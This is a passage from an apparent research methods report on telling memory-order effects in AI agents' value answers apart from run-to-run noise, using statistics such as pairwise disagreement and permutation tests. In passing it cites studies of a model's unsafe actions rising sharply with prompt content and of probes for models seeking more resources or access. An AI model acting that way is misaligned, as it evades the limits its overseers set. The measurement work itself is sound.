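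Wu and colleagues call their test path-dependent, but it cannot identify path dependence as this report defines it. The last step always has the highest stakes, so even a model without any memory could choose differently there. The three presentations also give the model different amounts of text, so they differ in content. To test for order, one could keep the fifth step fixed and rearrange the four before it, but the stranger's knife makes little sense before the stranger appears, so independent dilemmas would suit this test better.

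### Undecided and firm answers

Questions about values have no correct answer to keep a model's responses stable, so reordering may change an answer the model is undecided about but not one it was firmly trained to give. Reordering is also unlikely to change how a model responds to requests that developers have trained it to refuse outright.

The difference follows from how a model turns its internal scores into probabilities. For a choice between two answers, the logit L is the logarithm of the odds:

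L = ln(p / (1 − p)), so that p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

Suppose reordering the memories adds or subtracts 0.4 logits. The table shows the result for different starting points, and also for a shift of 4 logits.

| Probability before | 0.4 logits up | 0.4 logits down | 4 logits down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 40.1% | 1.8% |
| 70% | 77.7% | 61.0% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 14.2% |
| 98% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 47.3% |

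The same nudge of 0.4 moves an answer's probability by about 10 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by less than 1 point if it starts at 98%. The effect on a score also depends on how the experimenter records the answer. If the office agent is evenly split between ratings of 3 and 4, the nudge moves its average rating by 0.1. If the experimenter records only the most likely rating, it can change the result by a full point.

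The results of Wasson and colleagues fit this pattern loosely. GPT-5.2, the most stable model when they reversed the options, was also the most decisive. In half of its sets, its choices followed one ranking with at least 90% probability for every pair. None of DeepSeek's sets met that standard, and its rankings changed in five of six cases. But DeepSeek was the second most stable of the five models, so decisiveness is only part of the explanation.

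However, a model's high confidence in an answer doesn't show that the answer is stable. In 17 of Kang's 18 pairs, more than half of the measured probabilities were above 99% or below 1%, yet many of these answers reversed with question order. Moving an answer from 99% to 1% takes 9.2 logits, far more than the nudge in the example. The experimenter therefore has to rearrange the context and measure again to find out whether an answer is stable.

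The content of a prompt can also override trained caution. Sonnet 4.6's rise from under 1% to 81% unsafe actions would take a shift of about 6 logits if all the scenarios were alike. Sauter and Schirmer found that models which usually followed the moral rules shifted about as much as the others when the details of a dilemma changed. Their test was not sensitive enough for this result to contradict the logistic argument. A small nudge changes a probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.19 at 25% and 0.25 at 50%. The argument therefore predicts a clear difference only for answers close to 0 or 100%, and averaging over many dilemmas blurs that difference.

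### Which figures come from values

The nudge of 0.4 logits is an illustration, not a measurement. The figures from Geng, Sauter and Schirmer, Liang, Wasson and Wu and their colleagues come from moral or political choices, or from conduct that reflects them. The figures on rating scales, personality items and survey questions come from attitudes and self-descriptions, which are close to values. However, Kang's and Armstrong's questions also include ordinary judgments, such as whether chess is a sport.

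The estimates in the two preceding sections, on solved examples and on the position of a passage, come from tasks with right answers. So do two recent measurements that record changes in probability or log-odds instead of accuracy. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) gave Gemma 4 two documents that disagreed about a fact. Document position moved the answer by 0.265 nats (natural-log units, also used for logits), and the way the prompt described the sources moved it by 1.054 nats. If the model started evenly split between the two answers, these shifts would be about 7 and 24 percentage points. The position effect varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headers and with how much text the documents shared.

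In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same piece of evidence moved four models' stated probabilities more when it came first among ten items than when it came later. Letting Qwen3 write out its reasoning reduced this difference by 0.49 decibels, or about 0.11 logits.

The figures on values mostly come from reordering answer options or questions, while those from factual tasks come from reordering the material that the model has to use. A shuffled-memory experiment reorders that kind of material and measures values, and none of the studies in this section does both. The message shuffle by Al-Tawaha and colleagues comes closer, but it may also have changed what some of the memory systems stored. An experimenter can measure the effect of order alone by shuffling the order in which the agent's own memories are displayed and using the same value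 probes for each order.

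## Measuring order effects against run-to-run noise

To measure an order effect, the experimenter gives the model each value probe several times with the memories in one order, then does the same with several other orders. The noise floor is the rate at which answers disagree between runs with the same order. Subtracting it from the rate at which answers disagree between different orders gives the order excess.

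To measure run-to-run noise, the experimenter has to repeat each run from the step that the shuffle changes. For a display shuffle, sending the same prompt again is enough. For an arrival shuffle, the experimenter has to rebuild the memory store from the same sequence of records, because a language model that summarises them may write a different summary each time. For a task shuffle, the agent has to repeat its whole history. If the experimenter repeats only the final question, random differences between two stores will look like an effect of order.

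### Why identical calls give different answers

A language model gives each possible next token a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The temperature T controls how random the draw is. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the office agent is choosing between ratings of 4 and 3, and the score for 4 is higher by 0.4. The probability of a 4 is then 60% at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At temperature 0, the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score.

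Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that commercial services return different answers to identical calls even at temperature 0, which should make the answers identical. The lab requested 1,000 completions of one prompt from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts.

The run-to-run noise comes from rounding. A computer rounds each sum, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the same batch may give the same result every time, but users can't control which other requests share their batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the tiny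 differences then spread through the model's layers and into later tokens. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they change the text when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores.

Long reasoning gives these differences more chances to change the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with the model always choosing the most likely token. For a small reasoning model on a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of accuracy reached 9% with the usual 16-bit numbers and was almost zero with 32-bit numbers. The competition has 30 problems, so 9% is about three of them.

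Run-to-run differences are rarer in ordinary completions. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of calls to OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds, the outputs diverged at only a few places in the text. A rating is likely to be such a place when the model gives two scores nearly equal probability.

Experimenters who run an open model themselves can remove this noise. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 of the lab's completions were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this software for a widely used server program and reports that it slows the server by about 34% on average. With proprietary models, experimenters may not even be able to choose the temperature. In May 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's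 interfaces for reasoning models rejected the setting.

### Pairwise disagreement

The flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes at least once, depends on how many times the experimenter asks. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a question 95% of the time and one other answer 5% of the time. The chance of at least one change over K runs is

1 − 0.95^K − 0.05^K.

| Runs | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
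|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flip | 9.5% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

The model is equally stable in every column. An experimenter who runs the original order twice and then tries six shuffles would find a rise from 9.5% to 26.5% even if order had no effect.

Pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of answers that differ, avoids this problem. Its expected value is 9.5% for this question whatever the number of runs, and more runs only make the estimate more precise. The order excess is then

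order excess = B − W,

where B is the share of disagreeing pairs among answers from two different orders, and W is the share among answers from the same order, averaged over all the orders. Xu and colleagues used this measure to compare their two ways of building a memory store.

For example, suppose the office agent answers one probe four times in each of three orders.

| Order of memories | Ratings | Disagreeing pairs within the order |
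|---|---|---|
| A B C D | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3 of 6 |
| D C B A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 of 6 |
| B D A C | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 3 of 6 |

Of the 18 pairs of answers from the same order, 6 disagree, so W is 33%. Of the 48 pairs from different orders, 26 disagree, so B is 54%. The order excess is therefore 21 percentage points. The experimenter would repeat this for every probe and average the results. For ratings, the squared difference between two answers can replace disagreement, so that a change from 5 to 1 counts more than a change from 5 to 4.

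Subtracting flip rates would be much less useful here. The answer changes at least once across the three orders, but it also changes between runs of the first order. The difference in flip rates would be zero if the experimenter had repeated only the first order, and 100% if they had repeated only the second.

Pairwise disagreement also requires repeats of every order. If a model gives a certain answer with probability p in one order and q in another, and there are only two possible answers, the expected excess is

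[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

With p = 90% and q = 70%, the two orders disagree 34% of the time. Runs of the first order disagree with each other 18% of the time and runs of the second 42%, for an average of 30%, so the true excess is 4 points. Subtracting only the first order's noise would give 16 points, and subtracting only the second's would give −8.

The square also makes the excess depend heavily on temperature. Suppose the logit for a rating of 4 is 0.2 above the logit for 3 in the original order and 0.2 below it in a shuffled one. At temperature 0, the two orders always disagree and repeated runs of the same order always agree, apart from rounding effects, so the order excess is 100 points. At temperature 1, the probability of a 4 falls from 55% to 45%, and the excess is 1 point. Temperature 0 gives a low noise floor, but it can make a small shift in preference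 look like a complete reversal. The experimenter should measure at the agent's normal temperature. If the service provides answer probabilities, comparing them directly is better still.

### An audit of 18 models

In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli used an audit called Facet-Probe to test 18 models that accept both text and images on five kinds of reordering. They asked each question once in each of six orders and counted a flip if any of the answers differed. When they reordered the options of a multiple-choice question, they counted a flip only if the model chose different content, since the letters had moved. They also screened out questions that refer to the position of an image, which removed 52 of the 70 questions in one dataset.

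The table gives flip rates in percent, without any subtraction for noise.

| Reordered material | Average of 18 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.5-VL 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36 | 11 | 13 | 27 |
| Passages of evidence | 41 | 13 | 24 | 34 |
| Ranked documents | 26 | 8 | 11 | 29 |
| Sets of images | 24 | 10 | 13 | 26 |
| Mixed text and images | 50 | 25 | 26 | 38 |

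Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most stable model, with an average flip rate of 13.4% across the five kinds. More capable models generally flipped less (rank correlation −0.95), although many of the 18 models belong to the same few families. Passages of evidence are the closest match to memories in a prompt, and their flip rates ranged from 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 72% for the smallest Qwen model.

Paruchuri and colleagues asked two Gemini models the same questions six times in the standard order, at temperature 0, to find out how many flips were noise.

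| Questions and model | Same order six times | Six different orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions with retrieved evidence, Gemini Pro | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Medical questions with retrieved evidence, Gemini Flash | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Medical image sets, Gemini Pro | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medical image sets, Gemini Flash | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

On the questions with retrieved evidence, the noise floor was more than half of Gemini Pro's flip rate and about 70% of Flash's. The audit had 150 such questions, so the difference between each model's flip rate and its noise floor has a 95% margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points if the two rates are treated as independent. The true margin is probably smaller, because both rates come from the same questions. On exam questions with reordered options, order accounted for a larger share of the flip rate, about 51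 to 75%.

The control covered only the standard order, so noise in the other five is unknown. Subtracting flip rates also leaves little room for an order effect to show when noise is high. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1, Gemini Pro's excess for answer options and evidence passages fell from about 5 points to between 1 and 2. The same team also measured the swing in accuracy between orders, corrected for noise. For answer options, this swing fell proportionally much less, from 13 points to 10. Order still mattered at the higher temperatures, but noise hid most of its effect on the flip rate.

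Run-to-run noise also differs between models. In a separate check, the team repeated each order three times on six proprietary models. Disagreement among the repeats was 6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 31% for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. Taking the majority of the three answers changed the flip rates by at most 4 points, which suggests that noise did not cause most of the flips.

### When reordering changed nothing

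The effect of reordering varied by task. When the Gemini models had to pick a tool and the request made the right choice clear, reordering the tool descriptions changed none of 200 answers. On a harder set of requests, it changed the answer more than half the time. Reordering solved examples changed at most 0.5% of answers to school mathematics problems, but 32 to 54% on programming tasks. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that this is because the mathematics problems have a single correct answer, while a programming task allows many equivalent solutions. A value probe is more like the programming tasks in this respect.

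More reasoning reduced flips only on hard questions. Gemini Pro's flip rate on the medical questions with retrieved evidence fell from 41% to 28% when its reasoning limit rose from 1,000 to 24,000 tokens. On easier exam questions, the rates of both Gemini models stayed between 8% and 12%. Without a same-order control at each limit, it is unclear whether longer reasoning made the model less sensitive to order or just less noisy. Even the lowest medical rate in this test is above the 20% in the control experiment, which used the same model and took questions from the same source. The reasoning test used at most 100 questions, so part of the gap may come from which questions it included.

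The team acknowledges that it checked the noise floor only for Gemini, so the panel averages of 24 to 50% are not estimates of the order effect alone. It also tested only six orders, a small sample of those possible, and testing more would reveal more flips. The proprietary models ran on their companies' servers and the open ones on the team's own hardware, some in compressed form, which makes the two groups harder to compare. The audit mostly leaves out agents and long conversations, and it has no questions about values.

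### Stable accuracy and changing answers

These results seem to conflict with the position study by Li and colleagues, which concluded that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune to position bias. Even without extended reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy gap between positions was only 2.1 points in English. But the study compared average accuracy at each position, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change.

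Suppose that moving a passage changes 30 of 500 answers from right to wrong and 28 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although 58 answers (12%) have changed. The same cancellation explains why Xu and colleagues found many changed answers but little change in accuracy under the three-record policy.

The two studies also use different scales. Six answers form 15 pairs. If one of the six differs from the rest, 5 pairs disagree, and if the six split evenly between two answers, 9 do. Gemini Pro's flip rate of 13.4% over six orders therefore corresponds to a pairwise disagreement of about 4.5 to 8%, if no question received more than two different answers. Random changes to 8% of answers are enough to produce a gap of 2.1 points, as calculated in the section on position, so one model could easily produce both results.

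A value experiment needs both measures. The average rating shows whether a shuffle moved the agent in a particular direction, for example toward less honesty. The order excess shows whether its answers depend on order at all.

### Separating task order from sampling

Order effects can also be separated from sampling noise in an agent's score over a whole history. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested MemCon, a program that learns during use when an agent should retrieve, merge or delete memories, on benchmarks including ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks. They ran the agent five times, changing both the task order and the model's random draws, and it completed 67.9% of the tasks on average. They attribute 1.8 points of variation to task order and 1.1 points to the model's sampling.

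If these are standard deviations from independent sources, they combine to √(1.8² + 1.1²) = 2.1 points. That matches the ±2.1 reported for the five runs, although the paper doesn't define the ±. On this reading, task order accounts for 73% of the variance. The effect is small in absolute terms, since 1.8 points is between two and three tasks out of 134.

The split between task order and sampling is uncertain, because five runs that change both at once can't separate them and the paper doesn't explain how it got the two figures. If each figure is an estimate from five runs, the 95% intervals are about 1.1 to 5.2 points for task order and 0.7 to 3.2 for sampling, so the evidence that task order matters more is weak. Because the runs shuffled tasks, the 1.8 points for task order also include everything that followed from the new order, such as which plans the agent could reuse.

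A cleaner design runs each of several orders several times. The spread of scores within an order gives the sampling variance. Averages over m runs still contain some of that noise, so the variance due to order is

variance due to order ≈ variance of the order averages − sampling variance / m.

The next section uses variances of this kind to set a baseline.

### Controls with a known answer

A noise floor doesn't measure how much answers vary after a trivial change to the prompt. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this variation in its study of how stored facts about a user change a model's reasoning.

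The team used open-ended questions with no right answer, on topics such as careers, ethics and money. An AI labeller assigned each step of the model's reasoning to one of 11 value categories. The team then measured how much the sequence of categories differed from the sequence the model produced without any stored facts.

The negative control, which should have no effect, added filler words, blank space or punctuation before the question. The difference measure rose by 11.3% above the noise floor for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 2.0% for Qwen3-4B, and neither rise was statistically significant. The positive control, which should have a large effect, added a major life event, such as a bereavement or the loss of a job. The measure rose by 77.8% for Sonnet and 23.2% for Qwen. The method can thus detect a substantial change of context without reacting much to a meaningless one. Filler may still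 have some effect on Sonnet, because the 11.3% rise is about a seventh of the rise from a life event.

Fang and colleagues then expressed the effect of each kind of user information in standard deviations of the noise. To calculate the uncertainty of each effect, they repeatedly resampled whole questions and re-estimated the noise each time. The uncertainty of an order excess needs to be calculated the same way, because the noise floor is also an estimate and several answers to one probe are not independent.

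In a shuffled-memory experiment, the negative control could be to add blank lines between the memories without changing their order. If the blank lines change as many answers as a shuffle does, the result shows a general sensitivity to the prompt rather than an effect of order. For the positive control, the experimenter could replace a routine memory with one about a client who lost a contract because the agent kept quiet. If the ratings don't change, the probes are too insensitive for unchanged ratings after a shuffle to be strong evidence that order doesn't matter.

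### Errors that look like order effects

An experimenter can't separate order effects from noise with only one answer per order. Two answers help, but in Facet-Probe they revealed only 47 to 80% of the text questions that flipped across six answers. Using few probes also makes the noise estimate imprecise. If 4 of 40 probes get different answers in two runs of the same order, the noise floor is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 24%, so a 15% disagreement between orders would not be evidence of an order effect. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't replace repeated runs, because the flip rates in the audit were 9 to 62 points higher than the models' stated confidence implied.

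A company can also update a model without renaming it. Paruchuri and colleagues list this as a limitation and give their test dates, 4 to 25 May 2026, as a reference point. If an experimenter runs the original order one week and the shuffles the next, an update in between will look like an order effect. Alternating between the two spreads the effect of any update over both. Repeating a few fixed prompts at the start and end of the experiment may help the experimenter notice an update.

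Written answers add noise from the judge, the person or model that scores them. When the labeller in *DRIFTLENS* labelled identical responses twice, its labels matched only slightly more than 80% of the time. In Facet-Probe, an AI judge found 4.8 to 11.1 points more flips than a direct comparison with the reference answers. If an experimenter assumed there was no noise because the model ran at temperature 0, they would count the judge's inconsistency as an order effect.

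If the same judge also scores the repeated runs, its noise enters both B and W and largely cancels out. The judge's errors still make a real effect look smaller. For a probe with two possible answers and a judge that errs equally often in both directions,

measured excess = (1 − 2j) × true excess,

where j is how often the judge disagrees with itself about the same text. At j = 20%, a true excess of 10 points would appear as 6. The judge should score each answer separately and without knowing which order produced it, since a judge that receives all the answers together may look for contrasts between them.

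## Calculating how much change shuffling should produce

An experimenter can calculate how far apart the scores of two orders should be when order means nothing. The calculation needs two numbers, one for the effect of order and one for run-to-run noise. The agent's average score on the value probes is

score = μ + order term + run term.

Here μ is the average score over all possible orders and runs. The order term is how much a particular order raises or lowers the score, and it is the same every time the experimenter repeats that order. The run term is different in every run. The two terms are independent and average zero, with standard deviations sₒ for order and sₑ for runs.

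### The gap between two single runs

Suppose the experimenter runs the original order once and one shuffled order once. In the difference between the scores, μ cancels, which leaves two order terms and two run terms. The variances of independent terms add up, so

variance of the gap = 2(sₒ² + sₑ²).

If the terms follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation:

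expected gap = √(2/π) × √2 × √(sₒ² + sₑ²) = 1.128 × √(sₒ² + sₑ²).

The previous section gave 1.8 points for task order and 1.1 for sampling, so the expected gap is 1.128 × √(1.8² + 1.1²) = 1.128 × √4.45, or about 2.4 points. In 95% of cases, the gap is smaller than 1.96 × √(2 × 4.45), or about 5.8 points. A single shuffled run that scores 4 points below the original is therefore within the normal range.

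These inputs measure success at household tasks, not answers about values. An sₒ of 1.8 is close to the average of 2.0 that Li and colleagues found for reordered examples, but that figure also comes from questions with right answers. On the same household tasks, the variation depends on the agent's memory design. Jiang and colleagues report total variation of ±2.1 points over five runs for their own system and ±2.8 to ±3.4 for three others. If these are standard deviations, the expected gap for the most variable system is 3.8 points.

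Value probes may also be noisier. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked two small open models whether they would take opportunities to expand their own resources or access. The test had 30 basic questions in six wordings each, and Kaplan ran it twice on each of 40 combinations of model, training and settings, without changing anything. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 points between the two runs, which corresponds to an sₑ of about 2.1 to 2.7. If sₒ were still 1.8, the expected gap would be 3.1 to 3.6 points.

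### A pilot on the value probes

The experimenter therefore needs a pilot with the same model, settings and probes as the main experiment. The reasoning setting matters in particular. With reasoning on, one of Kaplan's models gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, and the test could detect a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, the model gave that answer about 85% of the time, and the test could detect only changes of 6.5 points or more.

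The pilot must run each order more than once so that the experimenter can subtract the variation between identical runs from the variation between orders. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests sensitivity to prompt changes, used one run per condition, so its estimate of the prompt's effect includes run-to-run variation and is only an upper bound.

If order has little effect, subtracting the run noise can give a negative value for sₒ². Hung (2026) splits the variation in AI preference scores in a similar way in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, and sets negative estimates to zero. Hung still identifies them in the results, because they mean the design couldn't separate the effect from noise, not that the effect is absent.

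A pilot with few orders gives an imprecise estimate of sₒ. With five orders, the true value could be almost three times the estimate. Six orders for each of four histories would narrow the 95% interval to between 0.77 and 1.44 times the estimate, if order matters about equally in all four. For an estimate of 1.8 points, that interval would run from 1.4 to 2.6 points.

### Why more runs are not enough

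Averaging R runs of one order divides the run variance by R but does not reduce the order variance:

variance of one order's average = sₒ² + sₑ²/R.

With the household figures, the standard deviation falls from 2.11 points with one run per order to 1.91 with three and 1.83 with ten, but never below 1.80. Similarly, Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that repeated answers to test questions reduce the noise in each answer but not the variation between questions. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers as independent. Running five shuffles three times each gives 15 scores, which are likewise not independent because they come from only five orders.

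Adding probes doesn't solve the problem either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divides each source of variance by the number of times it was sampled, so variation between prompt wordings shrinks with more wordings, and variation between judges with more judges. In its simulations, confidence intervals that ignored these sources missed the true value more often as the number of questions grew. Likewise, if one order makes the agent slightly more cautious on every probe, adding probes gives a more precise measurement of that order but no information about other orders.

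The original order is itself one draw. If the sequence means nothing, the same events could just as well have happened in another order, and the original score contains whatever order term came with the actual one. Let D be the original order's score minus the average score of K shuffles, with R runs of every order. Then

variance of D = (1 + 1/K)(sₒ² + sₑ²/R).

The 1 comes from the original order and the 1/K from the average of the shuffles. The table gives the standard deviation of D in points, for sₒ = 1.8 and sₑ = 1.1.

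| Shuffles (K) | 1 run per order | 3 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.01 |
| 20 | 2.16 | 1.96 | 1.88 |
| Unlimited | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.83 |

Going from one shuffle to five helps much more than going from five to 20. With five shuffles and three runs, D should be within about 4.1 points of zero for 95% of histories if the original order has no special effect.

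### The permutation test

The 95% ranges above depend on the normal distribution, which may be a bad fit if one important memory dominates the answers or if most ratings are at the end of the scale. A permutation test avoids this by comparing the original order directly with random shuffles. For a single history, it has five steps:

1. Draw m random orders of the memories, all different from one another and from the original.
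2. Run every order, including the original, the same number of times, and average the runs of each.
3. Calculate how far each order's score is from the average of all m + 1 orders, ignoring the sign.
4. Count the shuffles that are at least as far from the average as the original order. This count is b.
5. Calculate p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the original order is no different from a shuffle. Suppose the office agent's 40 memories give an average rating of 4.0 in their original order, and the average across that order and 19 shuffles is 3.7. If two of the shuffles are also at least 0.3 away from 3.7, then three of the 20 orders are, counting the original, so p = 3/20 = 0.15.

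If the original order has no special effect, it is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 orders (the original and m shuffles), so it is the most extreme with probability 1/(m + 1). With 19 shuffles, this probability is 0.05. With 18, the lowest possible p-value is 0.053, so no result could reach the usual 0.05 threshold. The number of memories also limits how low the p-value can be. Three memories have only six orders, so p can't fall below 0.17. Four have 24 orders, which lowers the minimum to 0.042.

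Calculating p as b/m is a common mistake that produces too many false positives, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the original order is more extreme than all of five shuffles, b/m gives a p-value of zero, although this happens by chance one time in six. With 20 shuffles, b/m is 0.05 or less by chance in 2 of 21 cases, a false-positive rate of 9.5%. The corrected formula, (b + 1)/(m + 1), counts the original order as one of the possible orders. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this formula is exact, including that no sampled permutation is repeated.

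The test should also use a single summary score. If the experimenter tests each of 100 probes separately with 19 shuffles, about five will reach p = 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction for 100 tests lowers the threshold to 0.0005, and reaching it would take at least 1,999 shuffles.

### What the permutation test takes for granted

The test is valid only if the m + 1 scores are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping the original order's score with any shuffle's score leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Giving each order the same number of runs helps, because an average of ten runs varies less than a single run. Reversed or hand-picked orders don't belong in the count because they aren't random draws.

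However, the experimenter did not choose the original order at random. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) distinguishes permutation tests from randomization tests on this basis. In a randomization test, the experimenter's random assignment of treatments justifies the p-value. In a shuffled-memory experiment, the p-value depends instead on the assumption that the original order resembles a random one. If similar memories cluster together in the original history and the model responds to clusters, the test may give a low p-value even when there is no path dependence.

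Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, which uses shuffling to find out whether a model saw a test during training. A model that has memorised a test should assign it a higher probability in its published order than in a shuffled one. But they point out that a model may assign higher probability to some orders anyway, such as those that put duplicate questions side by side. More than a few shuffles might then be at least as probable as the published order, even if the model had memorised that order.

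They solved this by dividing the test into many pieces. For each piece, they subtracted the average result of the shuffles from the result of the published order, then used a t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero. This requires the published order to beat the average shuffle consistently, but not to beat almost every shuffle. For an agent, the pieces should be separate histories, because the parts of one history influence one another. A t-test on the value of D from each history then also accounts for order effects with a random direction. It doesn't remove a bias that all the original orders share, such as clustering.

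### Changed answers and net change

Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the average moves less than the number of changed answers suggests. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no probes, worded so that "yes" is always the more honest answer, and about 10 of the answers differ between two orders. Each difference raises or lowers the share of "yes" answers by one percentage point. If the directions are random and independent, the net change has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 percentage points.

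The directions may not be independent, because all the probes follow the same reordered memories. If the grateful client moves to the end of the prompt, several answers about honesty may shift together. For n probes with disagreement rate d and a correlation ρ between the changes on any two probes,

variance of the net change = n × d × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.05, this is 100 × 0.1 × 5.95 = 59.5, so the standard deviation is 7.7 points. This correlation would be hard to notice in any pair of probes, but it more than doubles the expected movement of the average. The experimenter doesn't have to estimate ρ separately, because a pilot that calculates sₒ and sₑ from average scores over all probes already includes its effect.

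Cancellation is common in other comparisons of similar models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same test. The typical share of questions that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

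The number of changed answers doesn't show the signed drift, which is the net change in one direction. If 6 answers change toward less honesty and 4 toward more, the average falls by 2 points, but the total is still 10 changed answers, the same as for an even split. If the changes were independent, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, would happen by chance in 11% of comparisons.

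### How many histories an experiment needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. This is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra distance that makes 80% of results exceed it. With N independent histories, the standard error of the average D is its standard deviation divided by √N, so

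N = (2.8 × standard deviation of D / true effect)².

Suppose the original order truly lowers the score by 2 points, and the experimenter uses five shuffles and three runs per order. The standard deviation of D is 2.09, so N = (2.8 × 2.09 / 2)² = 8.6, which rounds up to nine histories. Each history has six orders (the original and five shuffles) with three runs each, so the nine histories need 162 runs in total.

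Nine histories is the minimum under favourable conditions. A t-test, which accounts for the standard deviation also being an estimate, needs 11. If the effect varies between histories with a standard deviation of 2 points, the variance of D rises from 4.4 to 8.4, and the t-test needs 19. The pilot's estimate of sₒ is also uncertain. If the true value is 2.6 instead of 1.8, even the normal approximation gives 17 histories.

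More shuffles of a single history can't make up for this. Even with unlimited shuffles and runs, D still has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more. Copies of one history with new random seeds don't help, because they all have the same original order.

If new histories are easy to produce, it is better to use many of them with few runs each. With one shuffle and one run per order, the standard deviation of D is 2.98, and the normal approximation gives 18 histories. That is twice as many histories as before, but only 36 runs instead of 162. This design can't separate order effects from run noise, so estimates of both have to come from the pilot. The five-shuffle design makes more sense when each history takes a lot of work to produce, for instance because people have to screen its memories.

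When the scores are clearly not normally distributed, the experimenter can instead simulate the experiment many times, drawing order and run terms from the pilot data, adding an effect, and counting how often the test detects it. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing model evaluations, which has a simulation option. The library's correlation setting would need changing for this purpose, because it links two models' results on the same question rather than the answers to different probes after the same shuffle.

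### Fixing the baseline in advance

An experimenter who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can make almost any difference look large or small. Before the main experiment, the experimenter should write down:

- the model version, settings, probes and scoring rules
- the rules for excluding memories or orders, and the random seed that generates the shuffles
- sₒ and sₑ from a pilot on other histories
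- the number of histories, shuffles and runs
- the main test, and the smallest effect that would matter

If the original orders are no different from random ones, an experiment with nine histories, five shuffles and three runs should give an average D within 1.96 × 2.09 / √9, or about 1.4 points, of zero 95% of the time. The shuffles in the main experiment provide a new estimate of sₒ. If it is much larger than the pilot estimate, the predicted range was too narrow, and the report should give both estimates.

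Hung's study of AI preferences shows how to commit to such a baseline. Hung tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes, such as being shut down or losing its memory, depended on question format. Hung also ran the same analysis on artificial datasets in which format had no effect, and the measure of dependence stayed below 0.365 in 95% of them. Before collecting the model's answers, Hung had committed to reporting any result within this null range as a null result. The measure for the model's answers was 0.876.

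If a model's apparent preferences depend so heavily on the question format, a baseline sₒ measured with 1-to-5 ratings may not apply to choices between two actions.

### Reporting that nothing special happened

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant difference doesn't show that the original order behaves like a shuffle. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends testing directly whether the effect is too small to matter. The experimenter first chooses a margin, for example 2 points in either direction, and then runs two tests, one to rule out an effect of −2 or lower and one to rule out an effect of +2 or higher. If both effects are ruled out at the 5% level, the experimenter can treat the true effect as too small to matter.

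This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval is entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% on its own side. The table shows how to combine the equivalence test with an ordinary significance test when the margin is ±2 points and D has a standard deviation of 2.1.

| Histories | Average D | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
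|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.4 | −1.5 to +0.7 | −1.7 to +0.9 | Equivalent to a shuffle |
| 12 | −2.5 | −3.6 to −1.4 | −3.8 to −1.2 | Different from a shuffle |
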